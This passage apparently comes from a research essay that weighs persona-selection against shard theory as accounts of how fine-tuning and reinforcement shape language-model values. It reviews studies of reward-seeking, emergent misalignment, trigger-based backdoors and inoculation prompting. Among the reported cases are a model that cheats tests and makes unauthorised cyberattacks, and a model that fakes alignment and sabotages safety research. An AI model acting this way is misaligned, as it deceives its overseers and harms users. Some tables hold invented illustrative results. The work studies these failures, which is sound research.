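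A second experiment used 14 coding evaluations and harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. Again the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so it hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that researchers had trained to cheat on tests was also much more sensitive to the grader, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

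These results strongly support the claim that reinforcement can strengthen reward-seeking, but it doesn't always do so. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

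### A persona, a shard or neither?

If reward-seeking belongs to a persona, other traits should come with it. For example, Turner suggests that models learn a stereotype of smart AIs chasing reward. A model that adopted this stereotype might describe itself as wanting reward and share other habits of fictional AIs. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* provides some evidence against such a broad change. It describes Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic trained to cheat for reward. In simulations of recent security incidents, Hacker-Opus made unauthorised cyberattacks, including one on the AI hosting site Hugging Face to get an answer key. The version without this training never did. Yet ordinary alignment evaluations showed little sign of a problem with Hacker-Opus, though a character who hides bad motives would also look fine in those evaluations.

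The gradual rise in o3 looks more like a shard gaining influence. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. They suggest that a model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat but think about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Reward-seeking would then be a context-dependent influence of the kind shard theory describes, and would not govern everything the model does.

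Thinking about what the grader wants could also be a strategy that many characters would use. A medical student who cares about patients still thinks about what the examiner wants. The measurements can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. In the second case, the goal could come from a persona while reinforcement strengthened the strategy.

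*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* offers a way to combine these answers. It defines motivations as high-level features that a network uses to simulate personas, and proposes that training reinforces these features along with the outputs they produce. Reward could then strengthen one part of a character without selecting the whole. For now, what Højmark and colleagues found is best described as a context-bound pattern, because their experiments show a growing response to beliefs about graders and didn't test for a wider change of character.

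### What heavy reinforcement does to the Assistant

Persona selection faces a harder test if reinforcement takes a model far beyond anything in its pretraining text. Bostock's *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes that the account is roughly true but argues that personas won't make a superintelligent model safe. The pretraining text contains many decent people but no real superintelligence, so the network would have to extrapolate what a superintelligent Claude would value. People revise their values by meeting new things and reacting to them. Training on vast numbers of maths and programming problems is very different, and Bostock compares it to growing up on heroin and electric shocks. The model's values might still match what people would come to value after long reflection, but Bostock sees no reason to expect it.

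Bostock pictures the network as a market in which many small predictors hold money, and those with more money have more influence. Pretraining gives more money to the ones that predict human text well. Reinforcement then moves money from predictors that contributed to bad chains of thought to those that contributed to good ones. This picture is close to the behavioral selection model, with predictors in place of cognitive patterns.

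On this account, the persona has a limited role. Suppose a robot is making coffee and a baby is in its way. A robot with a friendly character may never think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it did. But reinforcement also improves the processes that generate and compare options, which have little to do with character.

One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either. The comparison is unfair unless Bostock says how those people would grow. Another commenter expected no sudden change at superintelligence, because the motives that training had strengthened all along would mostly persist. That commenter worried more about a character that had only seemed good and might act differently once it discovered how powerful it was. A third proposed avoiding the problem by building AIs of roughly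 human ability to do safety research on what comes next, since pretraining text does cover characters at that level.

A more technical reply is that reinforcement selects from outputs the model could already have produced, which limits how alien the model can become. If each round of training copies the best of 1,000 samples, an output with a one-in-a-billion chance can rise to at most one in a million after one round. The next round samples from the changed model, so after three rounds the maximum reaches 100% and the limit no longer rules anything out. The argument therefore works for brief training but has little bearing on the long runs that concern Bostock.

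When asked about future versions of Claude, Bostock predicted a partly incoherent character with conflicting drives. The most dependable would be the drive to write code for Anthropic. This sounds like a persona whose shards have grown at different rates.

Daniel Kokotajlo expected heavy training to distort the Assistant gradually, without a second agent appearing, and Marks replied with the comparison to an evolved forelimb. In terms of selection, the Assistant is distorted if reward keeps modifying the patterns that make it up, and replaced if a pattern outside it, such as a general pursuit of reward, takes over its influence. Either process could produce the same rise in reward-seeking from one version of o3 to the next. To tell them apart, researchers could find the Assistant's representation in an early version, follow it through training, and suppress it at each stage. Suppressing it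 should keep disrupting the pursuit of reward if the Assistant is only being distorted, but the effect should fade if something else is replacing it.

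## The case that the two accounts are rivals

Someone who thinks the accounts are incompatible can accept that one network might contain both characters and separate influences on decisions, but would argue that the accounts disagree about what further training changes. Hardly anyone has argued this in print, so the case is a reconstruction, and it needs stronger versions of both accounts than most of their proponents hold. On the strong persona account, a network has a small stock of characters learned from text, and training changes which of them it plays. On the strong shard account, each situation activates separate influences, and training changes only the ones that were active.

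### Why a difference of level isn't enough

The easiest way to reconcile the accounts is to treat them as descriptions of the same thing at different levels, like temperature and molecular motion, but this works only if the parts interact enough to share one higher-level state. A gas has a single temperature only because its molecules collide, which spreads heat from one corner to the rest. If an insulating wall divides the container, each side has its own temperature, and someone who knew only the average would wrongly predict what happens when one side is heated.

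"The Assistant is caring" can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, caring and brusque personas are equally common, and comfort and patience each appear in 90% of caring conversations and 10% of brusque ones. Suppose developers reward comfort until the model offers it in 82% of conversations. If training only made the caring persona more common, that persona's share must have risen to 90%, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Patience then rises from 50% to 82% too, although developers didn't reward it. If training only strengthened a comfort shard, patience stays at 50%. The two figures for patience can't both be right, whatever level one describes the network at.

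The model's existing behavior won't settle the matter. Developers might have rewarded comfort and patience equally in the same conversations, strengthening two unconnected shards. "Caring" would then describe everything anyone had seen the model do, until someone retrained one trait and the other didn't change. The incompatibilist's case therefore depends on which traits change together when researchers train the model further or intervene on its network.

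### Characters in text or a history of reward

Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to take on traits from text even when no reward favours those traits. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when it does. If reward were the only source of a model's dispositions, it would be strange for the model to have a habit that accompanies bad decisions. A shard theorist can answer that panic may have been too rare in training for reward to remove it, but that doesn't explain where the panic came from, and text is the obvious source.

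A model can acquire a behaviour from text without practising it. Marks and colleagues cite Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This is one reason Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text. A shard theorist would pay more attention to which behaviours developers reward and in which circumstances.

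Since Pope accepts that pretraining supplies most of a model's cognition, both sides can agree that text and reward matter. To test the two accounts against each other, researchers could train four models, one for each pairing of two pretraining collections with two reward schemes. If the strong shard account is right, the choice of collection should make little difference to how the models behave in situations where developers gave rewards. On the strong persona account, it should still matter there, because the same rewards select different characters from different collections.

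In situations far from any reward, the strong shard account implies that training text determines the model's behavior, because no reinforced shard is active. The strong persona account implies that the reward scheme still matters there, because it has changed who the Assistant is. The persona account therefore predicts that reward affects behavior in more situations, even though it traces the model's values to text.

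### Similar characters or similar situations

Marks and colleagues expect training on a reply to make the Assistant more like someone who would give that reply. According to *Shard Theory*, a reinforced shard is more likely to trigger again "when given similar cognitive inputs". These predictions often agree. For example, both suggest that a model trained on warm replies to the panicking presenter will also be warm towards a student who is panicking about an exam.

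The two accounts make different predictions when a situation closely resembles the training examples but a good character would act differently than in those examples. Suppose the panicking presenter asks the model to invent sales figures for a slide. Because the request is so similar to the training examples, a shard that relieves distress would favour supplying the figures. If the training examples suggested someone conscientious as well as warm, the persona account predicts that the model will sympathise but refuse.

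Shard theory could make the same prediction, though, because a shard's "cognitive inputs" are representations inside the network, and one of them could represent who is speaking. If the comfort shard responds to "the speaker is a caring person", similar characters provide similar inputs, and both accounts predict the same spread. To make a distinct prediction, a shard theorist has to specify beforehand which representations activate the shard.

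Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of advance prediction for the persona account in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that a default persona influences a model's behaviour in every context, alongside local personas that particular contexts bring out. If so, the effects of training in a context close to the default should spread widely to other contexts. To measure closeness, they placed each of 15 system prompts before 10,000 passages of web text, averaged the model's activations at the last token, and compared each average with the one under the model's default prompt.

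These measurements came before fine-tuning, so the prediction could have failed, but behaviours did stay narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. But a system prompt sets up a situation as well as a character, so we can't tell from the distance between two averages which of the two, situation or character, the training followed.

### Drives that no character has

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from "unpredictable alien drives". A forum post, *how does reinforcement learning affect models*, argues that this stops being true under strong reinforcement learning. In its example, a model has learned to predict three people: rude Larry, careful Bob and honest Alice. Weak reinforcement might only make the model more like Alice, but strong reinforcement favours whatever earns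 reward, even if none of the three would do it. The post's main evidence is that heavy reinforcement can make a model's chain of thought harder for people to read.

Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether persona selection predicts anything about whether a model's chain of thought will stay readable. It should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thinking, but need not if the network treats it as a calculation that helps to portray the Assistant. Until someone knows which is true, unreadable reasoning is only weak evidence against persona selection.

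It is also hard to name a drive that no character has. Pretraining text is full of gods, robots and paperclip maximisers, and Marks and colleagues report that features for chatbots such as Alexa and for video-game characters are often active while a model plays the Assistant. They suggest that personas might stop being useful in AIs trained on industrial sensor or genomic data, or trained to run machinery in hundreds of scattered factories. Suppose such an AI came to value a particular pattern of vibration, and kept it steady at the expense of output, safety and its instructions. That drive is a better candidate, because few characters in human text have it.

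A persona theorist could still say that the Assistant had acquired an odd taste, just as it can learn the syntax of a new tool. But this would only be a change of wording unless the theorist also predicted what else should change. If the taste belongs to a character, it should affect how the model describes itself and what it chooses in other settings. If the drive appears only when the sensor readings do and changes nothing else, it looks more like a shard.

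### Is the router a shard?

The router is a harder case for the persona account because Marks and colleagues accept it as a real possibility. A network rewarded for engagement could learn to switch personas whenever it estimated that the user was getting bored, even though none of the personas wanted engagement.

For example, a user might say that it's late and they should go to bed. The current persona would happily say goodnight, but the router treats the message as a sign of fading interest and switches to a persona that loves to argue, which then insults the user's favourite film. This new persona sincerely wants to argue about the film and has no plan to keep the user awake. Someone who understood every persona perfectly would still not know why an argument starts whenever the user tries to leave.

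The router fits the definition of a shard. Signs of boredom activate it, it influences what the model does, and rewards for engagement strengthened it. It doesn't plan, but shard theory also counts simple reflexes as shards. The main difference is that, in the gated formula, an ordinary shard changes the score of an action, whereas the router changes q(z | x), the probability of each persona.

How much this supports shard theory depends on how elaborate routers can become. Marks and colleagues expect a crude mechanism that may fail in situations very different from training, but shard theory places no such limit on shards. If the chatbot had one simple router, we could predict nearly everything it does from its personas and a single extra rule. But if it had hundreds of routers serving different ends, we could learn about its style from the personas but little about what it was likely to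 do next.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that assigning a goal to a system only measures how well some formal model fits it. One problem they raise is how to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one. "Keep the user engaged" and "keep the boredom estimate low" fit the same conversations until a fascinated user starts sending one-word replies. A router that follows the estimate will then switch personas even though the user is still engaged. Researchers can test for this switch without deciding whether the router really "wants" engagement.

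### Alice and Bob

Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could deceive people without any of its characters lying. In their example, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob sincerely doesn't know the answer, but the user is still misled about what the system could have told them.

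The strong shard account adds a third possibility, in which the network keeps playing an otherwise honest Alice while a narrow shard blocks answers about the Olympics. All three possibilities would satisfy the developers, but in other situations the network should behave differently under each. The predictions in this table are derived from the example.

| What the network learned | Asked in the same message about an event in 2023 | Lies about other subjects |
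|---|---|---|
| To play an Alice who lies | Answers correctly | More often than before |
| To switch to Bob | Says it doesn't know | No more often |
| To block one topic | Answers correctly | No more often |

As another check, a commenter on the post proposed training a classifier to recognise the Assistant's lies from the network's activations and then seeing whether it also detects the switch to Bob. If it doesn't, developers who monitor a model for lying could miss this kind of deception.

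The example also weakens one of the persona account's practical predictions. Marks and colleagues expect that training an assistant to deny having a system prompt will make it more willing to lie in general. But the network could instead switch to a character who truthfully says it has no system prompt, and then lying elsewhere wouldn't increase. Predicting which will happen requires a further claim about which change training makes more easily.

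### Accounts that fit any result

Both accounts are flexible enough to describe any behaviour. In *R²A*, the hidden persona state z depends on the task and context, so a model that acts differently in two contexts may be in two different states. In the extreme case, every context x could have its own state, with q(z | x) = 1 for that state and π(a | x, z) equal to whatever the model does there. The persona equation would then reproduce the model's behaviour exactly but predict nothing about a new context.

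The toy formula for shards has the same weakness. One can give each context-action pair its own shard, which favours only that action and whose gate is 1 in that context and 0 elsewhere. If the shard's weight is log π(a | x) and the base score is 0, the action's score is log π(a | x), and the choice rule gives back π(a | x). If a behaviour turns out to be broad, one can add a shard whose gate is open in every context. The bundle view combines both kinds of freedom, so it can fit any result in more ways than either account alone.

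An account is informative when it limits these choices. Ten yes-or-no behaviours can combine in 1,024 ways. If a model has only three characters, and each determines all ten behaviours, then 1,021 of the combinations should never occur. Allowing 1,024 characters rules out nothing. A shard account limits the choices by specifying which contexts share a gate.

Persona theorists also need to limit how often they blame a behavior on the network playing its part badly. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may be using the numbers in the book to send a coded message. They count only the coded message as evidence against persona selection. Their theory therefore rules something out, but an outsider can't easily tell a hidden purpose from incompetence.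 Testing the ability separately can help. If the network gives the right boiling point whenever it plays a chemist, ignorance is a poor explanation for the mistake.

### What each side must fix in advance

leogao's demand for predictions registered beforehand applies to both accounts. A persona theorist would have to list the candidate characters before training, measure how strongly the base model associates each one with the rewarded replies, and say which features of a conversation can change the character. They would also need a rule for how much each training example counts. A shard theorist would have to say which new contexts share a gate with the trained ones, and whether evidence about the speaker's character can open it. A defender of the bundle view needs both sets of commitments, along with a limit on how long the description of the character may be.

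*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* suggests what such a commitment looks like. The researchers used their line relating familiar subjects to new ones to predict results for a model they had left out. In the median case, the line accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in sycophancy. However, the paper defines a persona as any consistent pattern of behaviour with a brief description. A good fit therefore supports the idea that traits spread predictably, but doesn't show that a character is responsible.

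If both strong accounts fix their predictions in advance, the results can also show that both are wrong. In the comfort example, the persona account predicts patience in 82% of conversations and the shard account predicts it in 50%. If the model is patient in 66 out of 100 independent conversations, that result is about eight times as probable at a true rate of 50% as at 82%, but about 180 times as probable at 66% as at 50%. This would be good evidence for partial coordination if a bundle theorist had predicted 66% beforehand, but no evidence for it if they chose the figure afterwards.

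The accounts also differ on how unified a model's values are. The introduction to Pope's AXRP interview gives two possibilities for what superhuman AI will look like, "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The persona account suggests a third, that a model is about as coherent as a person, with recognisable priorities but no single quantity that it maximises.

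In the table, "stated" marks predictions that an account's proponents made, and "derived" marks those reconstructed from their claims.

| | Account | What it predicts | What would count against it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generalization** | Strong persona | Training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, even in dissimilar situations | The trained trait changes greatly while the character's other traits stay the same | Stated by Marks and colleagues; "even in dissimilar situations" is derived |
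| | Strong shard | The reinforced behaviour returns when the network's internal inputs resemble those in training, and rarely otherwise | The behaviour spreads to situations that share only a character with the training examples | Stated in *Shard Theory*; "rarely otherwise" is derived |
| | Bundle | Related traits change together, with an extra change in the trained situations | Related traits don't move, or the trained situations show no extra change | Derived |
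| **Context-dependence** | Strong persona | Behaviour changes when a conversation suggests a different character, or when the same character would act differently | Cues that say nothing about character reliably change the model's values, and incompetence doesn't explain it | Effect of conversation stated by Marks and colleagues; the rest derived |
| | Strong shard | Behaviour follows the cues that were present during reward, whatever they suggest about character | Removing those cues changes little, while changing the evidence about character changes a lot | Derived |
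| | Bundle | Evidence about character shifts many behaviours together, while a situational cue shifts only a few | Evidence about character shifts one behaviour at a time | Derived |
| **Coherence** | Strong persona | A model's drives look familiar and fit one recognisable character within a conversation | A lasting drive appears that fits no recognisable character and brings no related traits | Familiar drives stated by Marks and colleagues; the rest derived |
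| | Strong shard | Which value wins a conflict depends on which shards the context activates | One ranking of values settles conflicts in contexts with very different reward histories | Derived |
| | Bundle | The ranking of values is fairly stable within a persona and changes when the persona does | The ranking varies as much within a persona as between personas | Derived |

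## Evidence on how narrow training spreads to other behaviour

The predictions about generalization are the easiest to test. Researchers train a model on one narrow behaviour and then check whether its other behaviour changes.

### Emergent misalignment and its controls

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in a follow-up study, *Conditional misalignment*, that about 20% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned. Some answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

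In one control, discussed earlier, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. A second control paired the original requests with secure code. Neither made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so practice at coding can't explain the effect. Persona selection predicts both results. The strong shard account has more trouble, because a question about making money has little in common with a programming request except the character who answers. A shard theorist could reply that training strengthened a shard attached to the concept of harming the user. But that shard would be active in so many conversations that it would be hard to distinguish from a character trait.

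Rewriting the questions to resemble the coding tasks raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. If training had only made the Assistant more malicious, a code template shouldn't matter so much. The bundle view predicts both a broad change in behaviour and an additional change in situations like those in training, but it doesn't predict the size of either.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 insecure code examples with an arbitrary string in the user's message and 6,000 secure ones without it. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned ones otherwise. The string meant nothing before training, so it looks like a shard's gate, but it controls much more than whether the model writes bad code. A persona theorist can say that training turned the string into evidence about which persona is speaking.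 Someone who holds the bundle view would describe the same effect as a gate on the persona variable.

Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment from harmless data. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. None of the examples contained a harmful act, so the training couldn't have directly reinforced a shard for causing harm. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malice in the odd replies. Perhaps the odd tastes only weakened the usual Assistant persona without favouring a malicious one. Counting misaligned answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

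The counts are also imperfect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when different judges score the same outputs, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper also calls the reason for the broad spread "contested".

### Birds, Terminators and a biography

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues used training data that suggests a particular speaker. The model trained on archaic bird names, for example, said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century. Persona selection explains this easily, but the network may have learned only that the text is old, and it could represent a document's date without representing anyone's values. A better test would be whether the model also picked up a naturalist's interests, since most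 people in the 19th century were not naturalists.

The Terminator experiment is harder to explain without assuming that the model plays a character. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained to respond like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The training examples showed only good behaviour, so they can't have strengthened a shard for evil acts. The model must have used information about the films from earlier training. This is the clearest result in favour of persona selection, although it also shows that a character's values can reverse when one fact about the situation changes.

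A third experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for that format, it could take on Hitler's identity and become broadly misaligned. In Dubiński and colleagues' version, when prompts asked for the format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

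Each answer in the training data, such as liking Wagner, is harmless, and the answers identify Hitler only when taken together. Separate shards for music and other preferences would not explain the misalignment. But the model took on the character only when the format was present, and the format has nothing to do with Hitler. The same small dataset seems to have taught the model both a character and a condition for adopting it.

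### The same outputs under different prompts

Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example in three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks and unusual tastes. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 for all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour without the added prompt, as we'd expect if they had learned that the Assistant writes insecure code but not that it is malicious. For the insecure code, an arbitrary string did not help, and neither did a placebo prompt that was worded like an effective one but didn't mention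 errors.

In a smaller experiment, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on replies in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" during this second stage reduced how much Spanish the model learned to use by default, about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. What the model had been taught about a named speaker can therefore change what it learns from the same text.

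However, inoculation can work where character seems irrelevant. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4, and the others scored 0, 1 or 2. Telling the model during training to rate ambience reviews higher prevented most of the loss of accuracy that this false pattern would otherwise have caused. Instructions about a different concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

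Tan and colleagues suggest that the added prompt makes the training outputs less surprising, so there is less for training to change. The toy formula for shards gives the same result, so shard theory can also predict inoculation, though this application of the formula is a reconstruction. Training on an example changes the weights as a reward of 1 would. Suppose a shard has a preference of 1 for insecure code and 0 for secure code, and its gate is fully open. If the model would write the insecure code 2% of the time, the shard's weight rises by η × (1 − 0.02), or 0.98η. If a prompt has raised that probability to 90%, the weight rises by only 0.10η.

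If surprise explains the protection, prompts that draw out the behaviour more strongly should also protect better. In four cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly prompts drew out the behaviour and how well they protected against it. But surprise is probably not the whole explanation. Three instructions that drew out a lot of sycophancy gave little protection, and an example of cheating worked well in the model Mixtral even though it drew out no cheating.

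The model may also learn the behaviour but show it only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, revisited seven earlier setups and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus. When they trained a model to answer playfully in French, removing the irrelevant prompts after training partly or fully suppressed some traits. A fixed inoculation prompt meant to suppress only playfulness also suppressed French. Training with thousands of rephrasings of the prompt instead restored most of the French.

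With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and rephrasing the inoculation prompt removed its benefit. In the setup with capitalised Spanish, however, irrelevant prompts did not suppress traits. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and one training run per result. They conclude that gating explains part of the published effect, but that genuine inoculation matters more when the method works well.

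Dubiński and colleagues found further evidence of gating. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could make it misaligned. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

They also trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. The instructions "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also often made the models give their name as Hitler. If the behaviour depended only on evidence about who the Assistant is, an instruction never to adopt such a character should make Hitler less likely. The similarity in wording between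 these instructions and the training instruction explains the results better.

The inoculation results therefore support both explanations. The placebo and Bob experiments show that the prompt's content matters, and the Hitler experiment shows that similar wording can be enough to bring a character back. How much each explanation applies may depend on how much the training examples differ from the model's own writing. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt asking for them. When it was later asked the standard questions under that exact prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under prompts that were only similar to the original.

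### Why the broad change comes more easily

A model could fit the training data by writing insecure code only when asked to program, so it is odd that it so often learns broader misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues used a KL-divergence loss to look for ways of fine-tuning that avoid broad misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) suggested that the broad solution is more stable.

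Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning seldom finds narrower solutions, though they may exist.

A hypothetical example shows how a modest advantage could produce this default. Suppose training can raise a model's score for a bad answer by changing either a broad persona weight b or a narrow weight n that matters only in medical conversations. Each unit of b raises the score by 2 and each unit of n raises it by 1, so the total increase in a medical conversation is 2b + n. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, so b grows twice as fast as n. Each unit of b also adds twice as much to the score, so b accounts for four fifths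 of the total increase. Pretraining could give personas this advantage by making them easy to adjust, but a broad shard not tied to any character could have the same advantage, so the example doesn't by itself favour persona selection.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) present evidence for a shared mechanism. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, by how far each one pushed the model's activations towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

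Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports, and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Doing the same with random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The three shared heads usually influence which of two fixed answers a model favours, and swapping their outputs between models restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of that effect.

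This much overlap would be surprising if training had built a separate circuit for each subject. It fits a bundle whose parts share a cause. But the final tests used only nine prompts. All three datasets also consist of bad advice, so the shared heads might respond to requests for advice rather than to the character giving it.

### Misalignment behind a cue

Broad misalignment often disappears from ordinary tests when developers add good examples to the training data, but it may still appear when a prompt contains cues from that data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. None of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

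They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. A system prompt asking for answers formatted as Python strings raised this to 25.0%. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. This reduced misalignment with the coding prompt to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

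The control with requested insecure code is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues gave the standard questions an educational framing like the one in training, and 7.1% of answers from GPT-4.1 trained on the requested code were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The persona account predicts almost no change here, so it doesn't explain the GPT-4.1 result.

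Shard theory better explains when the misbehaviour appears in these results, because cues such as a fishing trip or a Python string are not evidence of bad character. But the misaligned answers go well beyond poisoned recipes and insecure code, which persona selection explains better. In the toy calculation, good examples would push the broad weight back down and leave the narrow one in place. To fit the results, that narrow weight must activate something like a whole character, not just the trained habit.

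Surface similarity can also mislead researchers about recovery. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to repair misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this apparent repair. When the researchers equalised the lengths and kept the meaning the same, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

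### Crossing character with situation

Most of these experiments change both the situation and the evidence about character at once. A decisive experiment would vary them separately. The following design is reconstructed from the two accounts, and its results are invented. Researchers train a model on replies to the panicking presenter that are clearly both caring and honest. Before training, they choose some test requests that resemble the presenter's and some that don't, along with some acts that a caring, honest person would perform and some that such a person wouldn't. After training, they measure how much more often the model performs each act.

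| Test request | Act | Strong persona predicts | Strong shard predicts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student is panicking about an exam | Reassure the student | Rise | Rise | +40 points |
| The panicking presenter wants made-up sales figures | Supply them | No rise | Rise | +10 points |
| A calm user asks for a third explanation of a formula | Explain patiently | Rise | No rise | +20 points |
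| A calm user wants to hear that a weak poem is brilliant | Say so | No rise | No rise | 0 points |

Acts that fit the character rise by an average of 30 points and those that don't by 5, a difference of 25. Acts in similar situations rise by an average of 25 points and those in dissimilar ones by 10, a difference of 15. This result would support a bundle and count against both the strong persona account, which predicts that situation makes no difference, and the strong shard account, which predicts that character makes no difference.

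Four requests are too few, because some acts may be easier to teach than others. Researchers would need many requests in each row, and a second training set in which a flatterer answers the same presenter. After training on that second set, the persona account would predict more made-up figures and more praise for weak poems. The strong shard account would still predict effects only close to the presenter's situation.

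Researchers would need to measure both kinds of similarity in advance. They could use a base model to estimate how likely it is that someone who gave the training replies would also perform each test act. To measure how similar the situations are, they could compare the model's activations on the user's message alone. Replies in the two training sets should also match in length and format, so that neither becomes an accidental cue.

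None of the studies above varies the two factors independently. The fish experiment changes the situation in which a question is asked but keeps the same trained model. The requested-code control changes what the outputs imply about character, but it also changes the training prompt, which can itself make the learned behaviour depend on the prompt.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* comes closer to a crossed test because it measures one trait across many subjects. Sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the trained one, so the situation hardly mattered. Unsafe advice spread less evenly. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope relating the transformed rates of unsafe advice in the two subjects was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models. Ordinary ways of restraining training, such as changing the weight decay,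 had little effect on the slopes. A full crossed test would train two characters on the same questions and check whether each one's other traits appear in the same new subjects.

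## Evidence on how behaviour changes with context

The fish-recipe and Terminator experiments showed that a single cue can change how a trained model behaves, but not how much else changes with it. If the cue changes the model's persona, traits unrelated to the cue should shift at the same time, whereas activating or deactivating a few shards should leave most of those traits alone. Most experiments measure only one kind of behaviour in each context, so their results usually fit both accounts.

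### Aligned in chat, misaligned at work

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage a safety research project 12% of the time when working on its code.

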